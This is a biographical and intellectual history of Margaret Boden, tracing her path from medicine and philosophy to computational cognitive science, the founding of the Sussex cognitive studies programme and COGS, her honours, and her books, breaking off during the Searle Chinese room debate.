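# Margaret Boden: Her Career and Work in Cognitive Science

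## Cambridge, Birmingham and Harvard: how Boden came to see the mind as computation

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British philosopher and cognitive scientist who used ideas from computing to explain how people form purposes, think and create. She spent sixty years at the University of Sussex, where she helped found a pioneering degree programme in cognitive science. In her books, she showed readers outside computing how artificial intelligence (AI) relates to the mind. She based this work on a view of the mind as computation, which she reached at 25, after medical sciences and philosophy had failed to answer the questions she cared about.

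Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, AI, philosophy, linguistics, neuroscience and anthropology, with computation as the common language. The abstract to Boden's *Mind as Machine* (2006) describes its project as "understanding the mind by modelling its workings". Most of its founders shared a computational account of mind, on which mental processes can be described as information processing, in the way a program describes what a computer does. A program for adding a column of figures lists what the machine does at each step, and the same list applies whether the machine runs on valves or on silicon. A computational account of remembering, or of wanting something, likewise describes what information a person takes in, what they store and what happens to it in what order, while leaving open which cells carry out these steps.

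### Medicine, then philosophy

Boden grew up mostly in London, the daughter of a civil servant, and went to the City of London School for Girls, where biology was her passion. On Friday afternoons she skipped games whenever she could to read on the floor of Foyle's bookshop in Charing Cross Road. In 1951, as a teenager, she went to the Festival of Britain and saw the neurophysiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, small mobile robots with simple sensors and a few electronic neurons, which reacted to one another and to a light. Phil Husbands, a Sussex colleague who tells the story in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*, thinks Walter's method of building machines with lifelike properties in order to understand life stayed with her.

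Boden meant to be a psychiatrist. In *A Polymath at Play* (2014), an interview with the *American Journal of Play*, she recalled that while still at school she wanted to know how the mind worked, what happened when it went wrong and how it related to the brain. She went to Newnham College, Cambridge, to read medicine. The choice of university turned out to matter, because Cambridge lets students take Part I of a degree in one subject and then change to another. She finished Part I of Natural Sciences in two years, as about a fifth of students did, and her director of studies told her that she had the top mark in the university.

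None of the obvious subjects for the next year suited her. The psychology lectures were "very, very rat oriented", and the department's good work on vision was mostly optics. Neurophysiology fascinated her, but it would have meant spending two days a week injecting adrenaline into a dying cat. So she turned to moral sciences, Cambridge's old name for philosophy. She had learned only at her college interview that it could be studied at university. She planned to stay a year and then start clinical training at St Thomas's Hospital in London, but she enjoyed philosophy enough to ask the hospital to hold her place for a second year.

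She never took up the place, so she never qualified as a doctor. The University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025) credits her with an undergraduate degree in medicine, and one of the Cognitive Science Society's contributors calls her a medical graduate. The British Academy correctly describes her subject as "medical sciences", because she had completed the scientific half of a medical education without doing any clinical training.

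Boden insisted on having Margaret Masterman as her philosophy supervisor, although Newnham considered Masterman a maverick and did not want her teaching its students. Masterman ran the Cambridge Language Research Unit, one of the first groups to work on machine translation. The unit had no computer, so a colleague, Roger Needham, carried its punched cards to the university's computer laboratory each night and ran them there.

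Accounts conflict on whether Boden took part in that research. Bealing (2014), in *Sussex AI expert recalls her ‘light bulb moment’ for Radio 4*, says she spent two years at the unit after her medical studies. The philosopher Steve Torrance, writing for the Cognitive Science Society and drawing on the preface to Boden's 2006 history, says she worked there with "primitive computing devices". Boden herself told the anthropologist Alan Macfarlane (2015), in the filmed interview *Maggie Boden*, that she was not working on machine translation and that Masterman was teaching her philosophy. She studied philosophy for exactly two years, the same length of time Bealing gives for her stay at the unit. Most likely, she was a supervision student who spent time around the unit, saw the cards and perhaps handled a few, but did no translation research of her own.

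Masterman set no essay titles. Boden, who was new to the subject and drawn to enormous topics, began one week to write about thought and language, saw that it was hopeless, and wrote a review instead. She reviewed "Decision, Intention and Certainty", which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and his Oxford colleague Stuart Hampshire had just published in the journal *Mind*. Hart and Hampshire held that someone who has decided to do something knows what she is going to do without consulting evidence about herself, as an onlooker would have to. Boden thought the paper was idiotic. *Mind* accepted her review, which Masterman had thought worth publishing. When the proofs came, Boden's father steamed open the envelope and slipped in a forged, very hostile letter from Gilbert Ryle, the journal's editor. For the next fifteen years, Boden continued to think about what it is to intend something.

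Hart and Hampshire's paper appeared in 1958, and Boden wrote her reply after studying philosophy for three months. This dates her change of subject to the autumn of 1957, which fits with two years of philosophy before she left Cambridge in 1959. Accounts that put the end of her medical sciences studies in 1958 may be giving the year of her first degree, which normally takes three years at Cambridge whatever subjects the student has taken.

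A few weeks before her finals, Boden received a telegram from Richard Braithwaite, the professor of philosophy and Masterman's husband, telling her to come and see him at once. He offered her snuff and sherry, then told her that Birmingham was interviewing for an assistant lecturer on Tuesday. Birmingham offered her the job on the spot. She asked for 48 hours, listed the arguments for and against psychiatry and philosophy, and accepted.

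Boden was happy at Birmingham but soon became bored. She told Macfarlane that the department was very good but orthodox, and that she wanted to do philosophy of psychology and of biology, which hardly existed. At 24 she gave a lecture on explanation to the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London, and argued that an explanation does not in general have to be true. She told Bealing (2018), in *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human*, that the chairman's entire response was "Just like a woman. Truth isn't important".

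She thought about going back to medicine, but the scholarship St Thomas's still offered her paid too little. She applied for a lectureship at Cambridge, and the panel argued over her for more than 45 minutes before choosing someone else. Braithwaite told her that the panel wanted a specialist in aesthetics, which she had called her *bête noire*, and that her talk of medicine suggested she had another career to go to. He also said that the philosopher John Wisdom had objected that, as a woman, she would marry and leave. While in Cambridge she talked to a friend, the neurophysiologist Charlie Gross, who sent her to the psychologist Oliver Zangwill, who pointed her towards Jerome Bruner at Harvard. She spent a day in Birmingham's reference library looking for money to go to America and found about two dozen sources, six of them open to women. One of these, the Harkness Fellowship, took her to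 Harvard from 1962 to 1964 to study social and cognitive psychology with Bruner, who had founded the Center for Cognitive Studies there with George Miller.

### *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*

Before term started, Boden picked up *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, in a shop on Massachusetts Avenue. She always said that the book changed her life.

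Much American psychology at the time took the reflex as its unit: a stimulus goes in, a response comes out, and the theorist relates one to the other. Miller, Galanter and Pribram put a feedback loop in its place and called it the TOTE unit, for "test, operate, test, exit". Boden's illustration for Macfarlane was taste. Filled out a little, it runs like this for someone who has just bitten into a fruit:

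1. Test: is the taste sour? Suppose it is.
2. Operate: spit.
3. Test again: is the taste still sour? If so, go back to step 2.
4. Exit: once the answer is no, stop, and let the next piece of behaviour begin.

A reflex theory only pairs the sour taste with spitting. In the loop, the person keeps spitting until the test is satisfied, so the number of repetitions depends on the result and need not be set beforehand. The test also needs a standard to compare the world with, which mattered a great deal for what Boden did next.

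Loops can sit inside other loops. In the book's best-known example, a carpenter hammers a nail. The outer loop tests whether the nail still sticks up, and its "operate" step contains two smaller loops, one for raising the hammer and one for bringing it down. Miller and his colleagues called this kind of hierarchy, which controls the order of a creature's actions, a Plan, and they compared it to a computer program.

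Miller, Galanter and Pribram had little to build on, since by Boden's count only about four interesting programs existed in 1960. The most important for their book was the General Problem Solver of Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, which compared the present state of a problem with the desired state and chose an operation to reduce the difference. From there the book went on to discuss memory, language, animal behaviour, personality and hypnosis. Boden thought it "hugely simplistic", but she also regarded it as the manifesto for cognitive science, because no one before had tried to apply the idea of programming to the whole of psychology.

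She mainly learned from it to spell out each step of a mental process. A psychologist can write that a patient has repressed a painful memory, and most readers will accept it. Anyone who tries to write a program for repression has to decide where the memory is stored, what marks it as painful, what happens when something else calls it up, and what that step requires. If an instruction is missing, as Boden put it in *A Polymath at Play*, nothing happens. She did some modelling on punched cards at Bruner's centre, according to Torrance, but she did not believe that psychologists had to write programs to benefit from them, only that they had to ask questions precise enough to answer with a program.

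This is also why she had missed the point of Masterman's work. Boden told Macfarlane that Masterman was asking what is in the mind, or how language and memory are structured, and that the processes were only implicit. Writing a program means defining processes and their order, and therefore asking how the mind works. Boden wished she had understood this while still at Cambridge, where translation had seemed unrelated to purpose or intention.

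A precise theory can still be false. A program that produces the right behaviour proves that one set of processes is enough to produce it, but people may produce it by other means. Boden accepted this, telling Macfarlane that a computer might do some of what we do in very different ways, and that very little was known about how the brain does most of it.

### An arm that ends at the sleeve

Boden first applied this way of thinking to a problem that had bothered her since before Cambridge. In hysterical paralysis, which doctors now usually class as a functional neurological disorder, a patient with sound nerves and muscles cannot move an arm, yet the arm moves under hypnosis.

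In *A Polymath at Play*, Boden drew on her knowledge of anatomy to explain why hysterical paralysis of the arm could not come from some sort of bodily switch that hypnosis turns on. Each spinal nerve supplies a particular group of muscles, so if an accident cuts a nerve, the paralysis affects the muscles that nerve supplies. No nerve or set of nerves stops where a sleeveless shirt ends, but the hysterical patient's paralysis does. It covers the arm as a layman pictures it, from fingertips to shoulder, which is not an anatomical unit. The limits of what the patient can do therefore depend on the patient's idea of an arm.

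To explain how an idea could do that to a body, Boden asked how one would give the same complaint to a robot. If the robot's levers and wires copied human muscles and nerves, cutting some of the wires would paralyse it, and so would an instruction to send no signals down them, but either way the paralysis would follow the wiring. To produce hysterical paralysis, the builder would have to add a representation of "arm" bounded by the sleeve line, enough vision for the robot to apply that representation to its own body, and an instruction not to move whatever the representation covers.

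Everything in this robot is physical, including the stored representation. But an engineer who had only the wiring diagram, and did not know that one of the stored structures represented an arm, could not explain why the paralysis stops where it does. Boden wrote a paper on the case soon after she read *Plans*, and she continued to cite the old clinical literature on hysteria, including Charcot and Janet, in her work on the philosophy of mind.

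The robot is still a thought experiment. It shows how a belief could set the limits of a paralysis, and the sleeve line is good evidence that some belief does. The example doesn't explain why a patient would come to follow such an instruction, or why hypnosis would cancel it.

### McDougall and explanation by goals

The arm is a small case of a general puzzle about purpose, which became the subject of her doctoral thesis. She was starting to write it when Sussex appointed her in 1965, and Harvard awarded her the PhD, in social psychology, in 1968. The thesis led to her first book, which friends called "the purple one" after its cover. *Purposive Explanation in Psychology* (Boden, 1972) covered behaviourism, reductionism, cybernetics and instinct, but its central theorist was William McDougall.

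McDougall (1871–1938), a British psychologist who was at Harvard in the 1920s, based his account of personality on instinct and emotion while behaviourists were trying to do without either. In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, he complained that American psychologists had been blind to goal-seeking, which he considered the most characteristic feature of human and animal activity. He also believed that because the mind has goals, physics cannot explain it. In *A History and a Defense of Animism*, McDougall (1911) argued for a soul that acts on the body, and McDougall (1929) treated purposive action as radically different from any mechanical event.

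Bruner had written the preface to a 1961 reissue of McDougall's book on animism, but Boden gave her own reasons for choosing McDougall. She thought he had real insight into purpose but had gone wrong in his philosophy, which made him a harder and more useful test than Freud, the obvious alternative for someone who had wanted to be a psychiatrist. Freud had always held the mind to be a material system, so a mechanical version of his theory would have overturned nothing. He also did not write about animal psychology, while McDougall covered the whole range. McDougall absolutely denied that intention could have a mechanistic explanation. According to *Creative computing* in Times Higher Education, Boden used computer programs to reinterpret his purposive theories. If that could be done for McDougall, there would be good reason to doubt that purpose and mechanism conflict.

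Purposive explanation explains behaviour by the goal it serves, which seems odd compared with ordinary causal explanation. Boden used the example of buying a loaf of bread in her 1973 paper "The Structure of Intentions", which the psychologist William Stephenson called masterly. A man walks to the baker's in order to have bread. When he sets out, he does not yet have the bread, and he will not get it if the shop has sold out. Having the bread therefore cannot be what causes him to walk there.

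Kenneth Colby (1973), a psychiatrist who built computer models of the mind, picked out her solution in a review of the 1972 book. The system's present concept or model of a future state directs its behaviour, rather than the future state itself. In a TOTE unit, this model is the standard used in the test, and such a standard can be as physical as the setting on a dial.

Even if the model of a goal is a physical state of the brain, a description of the brain can't replace a statement about the goal. In *Intentionality and Physical Systems*, Boden (1970) accepted that statements about intentional states, such as beliefs, wants and fears, can't be translated into statements about physiology. These states are about something, which may or may not exist. Philosophers commonly also claimed that where a psychological explanation is the right one, no physical account could be adequate as well. Boden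 rejected this second claim. In her view, a person is also a purely physical system under another description. The psychological and physical descriptions obey different logics, but everything the psychological one picks out depends totally on physical processes.

A man who wants bread might walk to the baker's, cycle to the supermarket or ring a neighbour to ask for a spare loaf. These actions share hardly any muscle movements, and they are alternatives to one another only because each would serve the same goal. A physiologist with unlimited knowledge might predict the man's movements in each case, including what his legs will do when he finds the baker's shut, but those predictions would not show that he was doing the same thing in all of them. Explanation by goals can therefore be indispensable even though every movement has a sufficient physical cause. It also doesn't add a force that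 competes with the nerves, as McDougall had mistakenly done. Colby accepted the argument that the two kinds of explanation are complementary, and that mechanistic explanation cannot replace explanation by goals without a loss of explanatory power.

Colby was a friendly reader, but he doubted that McDougall's theory was suited to simulation. He thought it was too holistic, because modellers make progress by simplifying and by taking one part-process at a time. He allowed that an adequate simulation might need most of the mind's parts. Boden's claim was about what a program could do in principle, so his doubts don't undermine her argument, though they do suggest that a working program based on McDougall's theory was a long way off.

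A harder objection concerns whose goals these are. A thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees because the householder likes it that way. A chess program pursues checkmate because a programmer wrote it to. If all of a program's goals come from its designer, anyone who uses programs to explain purpose has assumed purpose from the start, and McDougall could reply that the machine's goals depended on a mind all along.

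Boden largely agreed with the objector about computers themselves. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, in *Machines with a Point of View*, a review of her 1981 book *Minds and Mechanisms*, reported that she denied computers could even in principle have intentional states, except in a metaphorical sense. This doesn't undermine her argument so long as the program serves only as a model. The program has to show that an internal representation of a goal can steer a physical system, and it does so no matter who put the representation there. Human beings and animals have no programmer. McDougall traced their basic goals to instinct, and Boden devoted a chapter of the 1972 book to instincts and natural goals.

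Putnam doubted that she kept to the modest version. In the same book, in what he called her "selling mode", she also wrote of "machines with a point of view of their own". His criticism was reasonable. If a machine has goals only in a manner of speaking, then having a purpose requires more than a representation that steers behaviour, and what people have in addition needs explaining. Instinct is a reasonable candidate, since an animal's hunger serves the animal. But then biology explains why a goal is the creature's own, while the program explains how the creature pursues it.

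## Founding cognitive science at Sussex, and the offices and honours that followed

An explanation of purpose that needs both biology and programming does not fit easily into a university of single-subject departments. The University of Sussex, which admitted its first students in 1961, was organised into schools instead. Students chose a subject and a school, where they studied that subject alongside other disciplines, and staff from different subjects shared corridors. Luke, who worked in the School of Social Sciences and writes the blog *Luke's Notes*, remembered sociologists, philosophers, geographers, political scientists and social psychologists on his corridor. Boden heard about the university's plans shortly before she left for Harvard, and knew that she wanted to work at Sussex. She joined the philosophers in the School of Social Sciences in 1965.

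Three cognitive science bodies at Sussex are easy to confuse. The Cognitive Studies Programme began in 1974 inside the School of Social Sciences. In 1987 it grew into the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences, or COGS, with Boden as founding Dean. Sussex broke up the School in 2003, and the name COGS passed to the Centre for Cognitive Science, which brings together people from several departments but isn't a school. The University of Sussex's obituary of Boden dates both the Programme and the School to the early 1970s, which is right only for the Programme.

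### Four founders

AI came to Sussex through biology. Husbands and O'Shea, in *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, trace it to Stuart Sutherland's laboratory in the mid-1960s. Sutherland was an experimental psychologist who favoured computer models of what brains do. In 1969 Max Clowes joined the laboratory to work on how a computer could interpret pictures.

Clowes is best known for a method of interpreting line drawings of solid blocks, which David Huffman discovered independently. A program using this method labels each line as an edge that juts out or one that folds inwards. An edge can't change from one to the other partway along unless another edge meets it there. Constraints like this eliminate most combinations of labels, and if they eliminate all of them, the drawing shows an impossible object. Clowes's slogan was that perception is "controlled hallucination".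 Anyone who sees blocks in a flat drawing is adding knowledge about solid things.

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who had taught at Sussex since 1964, met Clowes at about this time. Sloman (2002) recalled in *AI and the study of mind* that Clowes constantly harangued him to drop his way of doing philosophy and take up AI programming, then bullied him into submitting his first AI paper to a conference in 1971. The paper won Sloman a year in Edinburgh, then the main British centre for AI, where he learned more than in any year since he was about four. He returned in October 1973, and with Clowes, Boden and the psychologist Alistair Chalmers he founded an undergraduate programme in cognitive studies. Until then Sloman had not known that Boden was writing about AI, although in 1968 she had read a paper called "Intentionality in Machines" to the university's Philosophy Society. Torrance, then a student,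 found the title baffling.

Husbands and O'Shea date the start of the Programme to 1974, as does Sloman (2001) in a tribute to Clowes that he put online twenty years after writing it. Sloman's recollections could also suggest a start in 1973. The founders probably planned the Programme during the academic year that began in October 1973.

The programme began in Social Sciences, across the campus from Sutherland's laboratory, partly because of what the biologist John Maynard Smith called the "Clowes-Sutherland exclusion principle". In physics, the exclusion principle forbids two electrons to occupy the same state, so he presumably meant that the two men could not share a department. When the programme began, the Lighthill Report had just advised the British government to stop funding most AI research, and Boden spoke bitterly of the report for years. A teaching programme for arts students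 was probably less exposed to the cuts than a robotics laboratory would have been.

Sloman credited Clowes with the early inspiration, while Boden told Macfarlane that she was "in a certain sense" the intellectual core of the programme. The two accounts are compatible. Clowes converted Sloman and shaped how the group taught. By the time the Programme started, he was Professor of Artificial Intelligence. In a history of the POP programming languages on a University of Edinburgh website, Sloman said he thought this title was probably the first of its kind in the world. But Boden's conversion had come at Harvard, seven years before Clowes reached Sussex, and she had trained in both philosophy and psychology, which the Programme set out to connect. In the radio programme that Bealing described in 2014, Sloman also credited her with being one of the first to realise why AI would be vital to old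 philosophical questions. Sloman mentioned Chalmers only as a psychologist and co-founder, so it's hard to say what Chalmers contributed.

Boden stayed at Sussex after Clowes and Sloman left. Clowes, who found progress in AI too slow, left in December 1980 to work on computing in schools and died of a heart attack the following April. Sloman moved to Birmingham in 1991.

### Teaching philosophers to program

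Boden described the Programme to Macfarlane as "a school within a school". Students kept their own subject and studied it alongside the others, with AI as the common ground. They worked in prefabricated huts next to the refectory.

The introductory course, "Computers and Thought", was optional and unassessed. Its first-year students came from the humanities and social sciences, and few had much mathematics. According to Sloman, the founders wanted them to build "toy minds" as other learners build toy cranes, by getting a computer to play games, make plans, analyse sentences or interpret pictures. Clowes liked to begin with a simple program that solved a puzzle. He then invited the students to see it as a small model of pursuing any goal, including their own goal of getting a program to work. Boden had learned a similar idea from *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, but the students also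 had to make the steps run on a computer.

The choice of programming language mattered because it determined how quickly a beginner could do something interesting. The group thought Pascal was too unfriendly and Logo, designed for children, was not powerful enough. That left Lisp and POP-2, a language from Edinburgh. They chose POP-2 because its syntax was more natural and its underlying rules were cleaner.

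At first, researchers used POP-2 by modem on a computer in Edinburgh, while undergraduates submitted their programs in batches to a local machine, an arrangement that Sloman called ridiculous. From about 1976 they could use Pop-11, a version by Steve Hardy that ran on a smaller computer at Sussex. Hardy added a pattern matcher, which lets a program compare a sentence to a template, such as "I am afraid of" followed by any words, and pick out the words that fill the gap. A student can build a simple conversation program from a few such templates and soon learn how little it understands.

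The teachers believed that people could learn a programming language much as they learn English, by using it. So instead of starting with lectures on grammar, they had students try out commands and then change programs that someone else had written. When one student asked, "Does that mean I'm a computer?", the founders answered yes, according to Sloman. This went further than Boden, who did not think that computers literally had beliefs or wants.

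Sloman believed that the course changed the way many students saw themselves. He based this on his own experience as a teacher, and he was writing in memory of a friend, but he also described failures. Some students found even small errors so painful that staff almost had to drag them back to the terminal, and some never learned to program in the time available.

Staff had to learn to program too. In 1984, when Boden chaired the committee that chose the philosopher Andy Clark for his first full-time teaching post, the offer was conditional on his doing so. Clark, writing for the Cognitive Science Society, recalled a small group of philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists whose common language was the concepts and tools of programming. They met in the "debugging room", named for the work of finding errors in programs, to pore over printouts of code or talk to Boden, Sloman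 and whoever was visiting.

The teaching system also brought in money. In the early 1980s the group moved Pop-11 to a larger type of computer and combined it with Prolog, a language based on logic, in a package called Poplog. Japan's Fifth Generation project and Britain's Alvey programme then sharply increased interest in AI, and few good tools existed for that computer. Poplog's sales had reached five million dollars by the early 1990s, and Sloman said that it paid for much of the growth of AI and cognitive science at Sussex.

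### Was it the first in the world?

Boden told Macfarlane that the Programme was the first of its kind in the world and that other universities copied it. Sussex and its admirers have repeated the claim in several versions, which need to be tested separately. Bealing, in her 2018 interview, wrote of the world's first "centre for cognitive science (including AI)". The British Academy Review referred to the first academic programme "in cognitive science with AI". The University of Sussex's *Professor Margaret Boden awarded OBE* (2002) claims that Sussex was the first university to offer undergraduate and postgraduate degrees in the area.

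Sussex did not have the first centre for cognitive science. The Harvard centre where Boden had trained opened in 1960. Edinburgh had a School of Epistemics from 1969, which Christopher Longuet-Higgins founded for people from different disciplines with an interest in the mind. The University of Edinburgh's *A Short History of the Antecedents of the School of Informatics* records that he used "epistemics" to mean the construction of formal models of the processes by which people gain and communicate knowledge, which is essentially cognitive science.

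Edinburgh was well ahead of Sussex in research but several years behind it in teaching the subjects of cognitive science together. According to the dates in the University of Edinburgh's *Teaching*, the School of Epistemics had no postgraduate programme until 1978 and no MSc until 1981. Edinburgh's first undergraduate course in AI began in 1974/75, about when the Sussex Programme did, but it was a single course in one subject. A joint degree in linguistics with AI followed in 1982.

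The serious rival to Sussex is Hampshire College, a small liberal arts college in Massachusetts that opened in 1970. In April 1972, members of its Program in Language and Communication proposed a full school of the same name, to begin on 1 July. The plan called for about twenty staff, according to the excerpt in Hampshire College's *Origins of the Four Schools*. It treated linguistics, computer science, cognitive psychology, philosophy and mathematical logic as one connected approach to language and thought, and it included AI. Sussex had nothing comparable until two years later.

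It is less clear whether Hampshire's teaching amounted to a degree in cognitive science. Neil Stillings, who wrote the overview of the 1972 proposal, represented the college at a 1985 conference on teaching the subject to undergraduates. According to Vassar's *June 23, 1985* (1985), Hampshire had taught courses in cognitive science since 1970, but in 1983 Vassar became the first undergraduate institution in the United States to offer a major in the subject. If both statements are true, Hampshire offered courses but no major before 1983. Vassar's claim covers only the United States, so it doesn't affect Sussex.

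Sussex therefore has a good claim to the first university degree programme to join AI with philosophy, psychology and linguistics, but the university's announcement gave no date for the first degree. Hampshire had already taught undergraduates these subjects together, though. Cognitive science was not yet a settled discipline. At the 1985 conference, George Miller, who co-wrote the book that had converted Boden, said it "remains an aspiration at this point".

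### The School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences

Boden became a professor in 1980 and Dean of the School of Social Sciences, which housed the Programme, in 1985. Torrance, then a visiting lecturer, remembered her and Sloman working hard to convince the university that a computer science department would not be enough. They wanted AI at the centre, and a home for psychologists, linguists and philosophers as well.

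They succeeded in 1987. Some accounts give 1986, but Pasha Parpia, who began a master's course that year, joined what was still the Cognitive Studies Programme. According to the university's 2002 announcement, Boden became founding Dean two years after she became Dean of Social Sciences, and the timeline in the University of Sussex's *Our equality, diversity and inclusion commitment* also dates the School's foundation to 1987.

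Boden chose purple, her favourite colour, for the official documents, and she insisted on the plural in "School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences". Blay Whitby, a former student who joined the School's staff, explained the plural as part of her inclusive approach, which aimed to "redraw the map of knowledge". The singular would have suggested a computer science department with some psychology attached, which the founders had long feared. At his farewell party, Clowes had said he hoped his colleagues would never turn their courses into mere computer science. Sloman argued that AI uses computer science but is no more a branch of it than physics is of mathematics, since AI also tries to explain people and other animals.

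Phil Husbands interviewed for a junior lectureship in AI in 1988 and got the job. A few weeks after he started, Boden walked into his office and asked him to explain the difference between two types of evolutionary algorithm, the subject of his PhD. He filled the blackboard with diagrams and equations. She accepted the diagrams but made him explain every equation in plain English, and advised him always to do that if he wanted a wider audience.

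An evolutionary algorithm applies selection to designs. To produce a controller for a robot, the researcher generates a population of small neural networks at random, tests each one, copies the most successful with slight changes, and repeats this over many generations. Husbands, Inman Harvey and Dave Cliff pioneered this method in the School, and in 1991 they and their colleagues formed a research group for evolutionary and adaptive systems. Its members went to seminars with the neuroscientists in Biological Sciences who studied insects and molluscs, because they thought simple nervous systems were the best way to find general principles. In 1996 the two groups set up a joint Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics.

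Some of this work challenged the Programme's founding ideas. Anil Seth, now a leading researcher on consciousness, took the School's master's course in the 1990s. In *From COGS to Consciousness*, he recalled that students still used Prolog to write programs that played backgammon. But Harvey also taught them that researchers were far too quick to say that something in the brain "represents" something in the world, and that they should perhaps give up the word for a while. Boden's accounts of the paralysed arm and of the man who walks to the baker's both depend on representations. Even so, Husbands and O'Shea count her among the senior staff who strongly supported the group.

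### The end of the School

In 2003 Sussex moved the School's cognitive psychologists into a single psychology department with the university's other psychologists, according to the University of Sussex's *Our history and vision*. A Department of Informatics replaced what Seth called "the much missed COGS". Boden kept her research chair.

She blamed the change partly on the Research Assessment Exercise, the periodic national review that graded British university research and helped decide its funding. In her view, it discouraged creativity by pushing staff and students to stay within narrow disciplines and avoid risks. Separate panels graded each subject, so a school of philosophers, psychologists, linguists and computer scientists had to divide its staff among several panels, and none of them judged the School as a whole.

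Assessment can't be the full explanation, though. The first national exercise took place in 1986, so the School operated under the system throughout its existence and flourished for much of that time. Sussex also chose to give up its mixed schools, of which COGS was one. Luke recalled that the Vice-Chancellor who dismantled them was an economist, and that the economists had never really believed in them.

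Interdisciplinary research continued after the reorganisation. The robotics centre remained open, and in 2010 Seth and the psychiatrist Hugo Critchley opened another centre to study consciousness. The present Centre for Cognitive Science contributes an interdisciplinary programme to several undergraduate degrees, and the University of Sussex says the centre's role is to foster collaboration among researchers across the university. But Boden had used the School to hire people like Husbands and to shape what students studied, and a centre whose members belong to other departments has much less control over hiring and the curriculum.

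### Offices and honours

Boden's main appointments and awards were as follows.

| Date | Office or honour |
|---|---|
| 1980 | Professor at Sussex |
| 1983 | Fellow of the British Academy |
| 1985 | Dean of the School of Social Sciences |
| 1987 | Founding Dean of COGS |
| 1989–91 | Vice-President of the British Academy |
| 1992–95 | Member of the Royal Institution's Council, and its Chair |
| 1993 | Member of Academia Europaea |
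| January 2001 | Honorary Doctor of Science, Sussex |
| New Year 2002 | OBE, for services to cognitive science |
| 2016 | Lifetime achievement award, International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL) |
| 2017 | ACM–AAAI Allen Newell Award |

The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, lists Boden under both philosophy and psychology, and she chaired its philosophy section until July 2002. In November 1990 she lectured on creativity and computers at the Royal Institution, a London body that promotes science to the public. She joined its Council in March 1992, served as Chair and Vice-President until 1995, and returned in 2002 to lecture on whether artificial life is possible. She was also a fellow of the Cognitive Science Society and of the American, European and British AI societies, the last of which Clowes had helped to found.

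Boden's OBE was in the 2002 New Year Honours, but many accounts date it to 2001, probably because the government published the list on 31 December. It is the only state honour on record for her, and there is no evidence of a CBE. When Sussex announced the OBE, it implied that she had gained her Cambridge ScD before she went to Birmingham in 1959. She must have received it later, because the ScD is a higher doctorate for a substantial body of published research, which she could not have had at 22.

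The Association for Computing Machinery and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence gave Boden the Allen Newell Award. The citation, reproduced in Academia Europaea's *Margaret Boden*, recognised her work on the philosophy and history of cognitive science and AI, "particularly in the study of human creativity". Newell had helped to create the General Problem Solver, the program that inspired much of *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*.

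## The main books: AI as psychology, creativity, and the history of the field

In her first book, Boden had asked how programs could, in principle, contribute to a theory of purpose. In the 537-page *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977), she examined existing programs as psychology. A program that models part of the mind is a theory of that part. Because a computer follows the program exactly, a reader can find the exact step where the theory goes wrong.

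### A neurotic program

Boden took one of her examples from Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist who had reviewed her first book. In the early 1960s Colby tried to simulate a woman in psychoanalysis who could not admit that she hated her father. He gave the program a stock of beliefs in the form of short sentences, each with a number for its emotional charge. In outline, it worked like this:

1. Pick a highly charged belief, such as "I hate father".
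2. Search for beliefs that conflict with it, such as "I must not hate father".
3. If there is a conflict, raise the number that stands for anxiety.
4. Choose a defence mechanism to suit the level of anxiety, and use it to rewrite the belief. Projection swaps subject and object, which gives "Father hates me". Another mechanism changes only the object, which might give "I hate the boss".
5. Express the rewritten belief but keep the original, so that the conflict can return.

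Psychoanalysts had long lists of defence mechanisms but rarely specified when a patient would use one rather than another. To write his program, Colby had to specify this, and also how a patient shifts her feelings about her father onto her boss rather than the postman. The program chose substitutes by comparing a few listed features of each person, and it represented anxiety as a single number. These are poor accounts of how people find substitutes and of what anxiety is. Boden thought the model crude, but its critics could identify the crude steps and propose better ones, which is hard to do with a case history.

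The book brought many people into the field. Husbands wrote in *Memories of Maggie Boden* that he was among "countless others" who first became interested in AI by reading it. Throughout the book, Boden used "she" for an unspecified person, which was unusual in 1977. "One for the sisters", she told Torrance, who recalled it for the Cognitive Science Society.

### Searle's Chinese room

Three years later the American philosopher John Searle published an argument that seemed to threaten the whole approach. In Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with a rule-book in English and boxes of Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out other shapes, which are good answers. He understands none of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the core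 of the argument in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer really understands. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. But he also drew the wider conclusion that a theory describing thinking as computation leaves out what makes it thinking. He argued that programs consist only of formal rules for handling symbols (syntax), while thoughts have meaning (semantics), and he considered it a simple logical truth that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

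Boden and Searle argued about this on British television on 29 February 1984, in an hour-long programme that Ted Honderich introduced for the series *Voices*. Flicklist's listing, *Artificial Intelligence* (1984), credits Boden with the view that computers will be able to replicate understanding and consciousness. This is stronger than her published position, since three years earlier she had denied that computers could have beliefs or wants except in a metaphorical sense. Boden and Searle disagreed mainly about whether computation could explain such states.

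Boden gave her full answer to Searle in 1988, in *Escaping from the Chinese Room*. She rejected his claims that formal theories cannot help to explain the mind and that computer hardware obviously lacks the brain's power to produce it.

Boden first addressed Searle's comparison of thought to biological processes such as photosynthesis, which depend on particular chemicals. Chemists know what photosynthesis produces and how, but nobody knows how brain tissue produces meaning. On the face of it, it is no more obvious that brain tissue does this than that silicon could. Boden thought the chemistry mattered because of the information it carried. *Robot Intentionality II*, a set of lecture notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, illustrates the point with billiards. Cubes made of the same material as the balls would ruin the game, because the shape matters more than the material.

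Searle could accept most of this. The case against AI in Dria's *Debate on AI & Mind*, a transcript of the broadcast, leaves open the possibility that Martians might think with green slime, or that silicon chips might think, as long as they have powers equal to the brain's. His argument requires only that running a program does not supply those powers.

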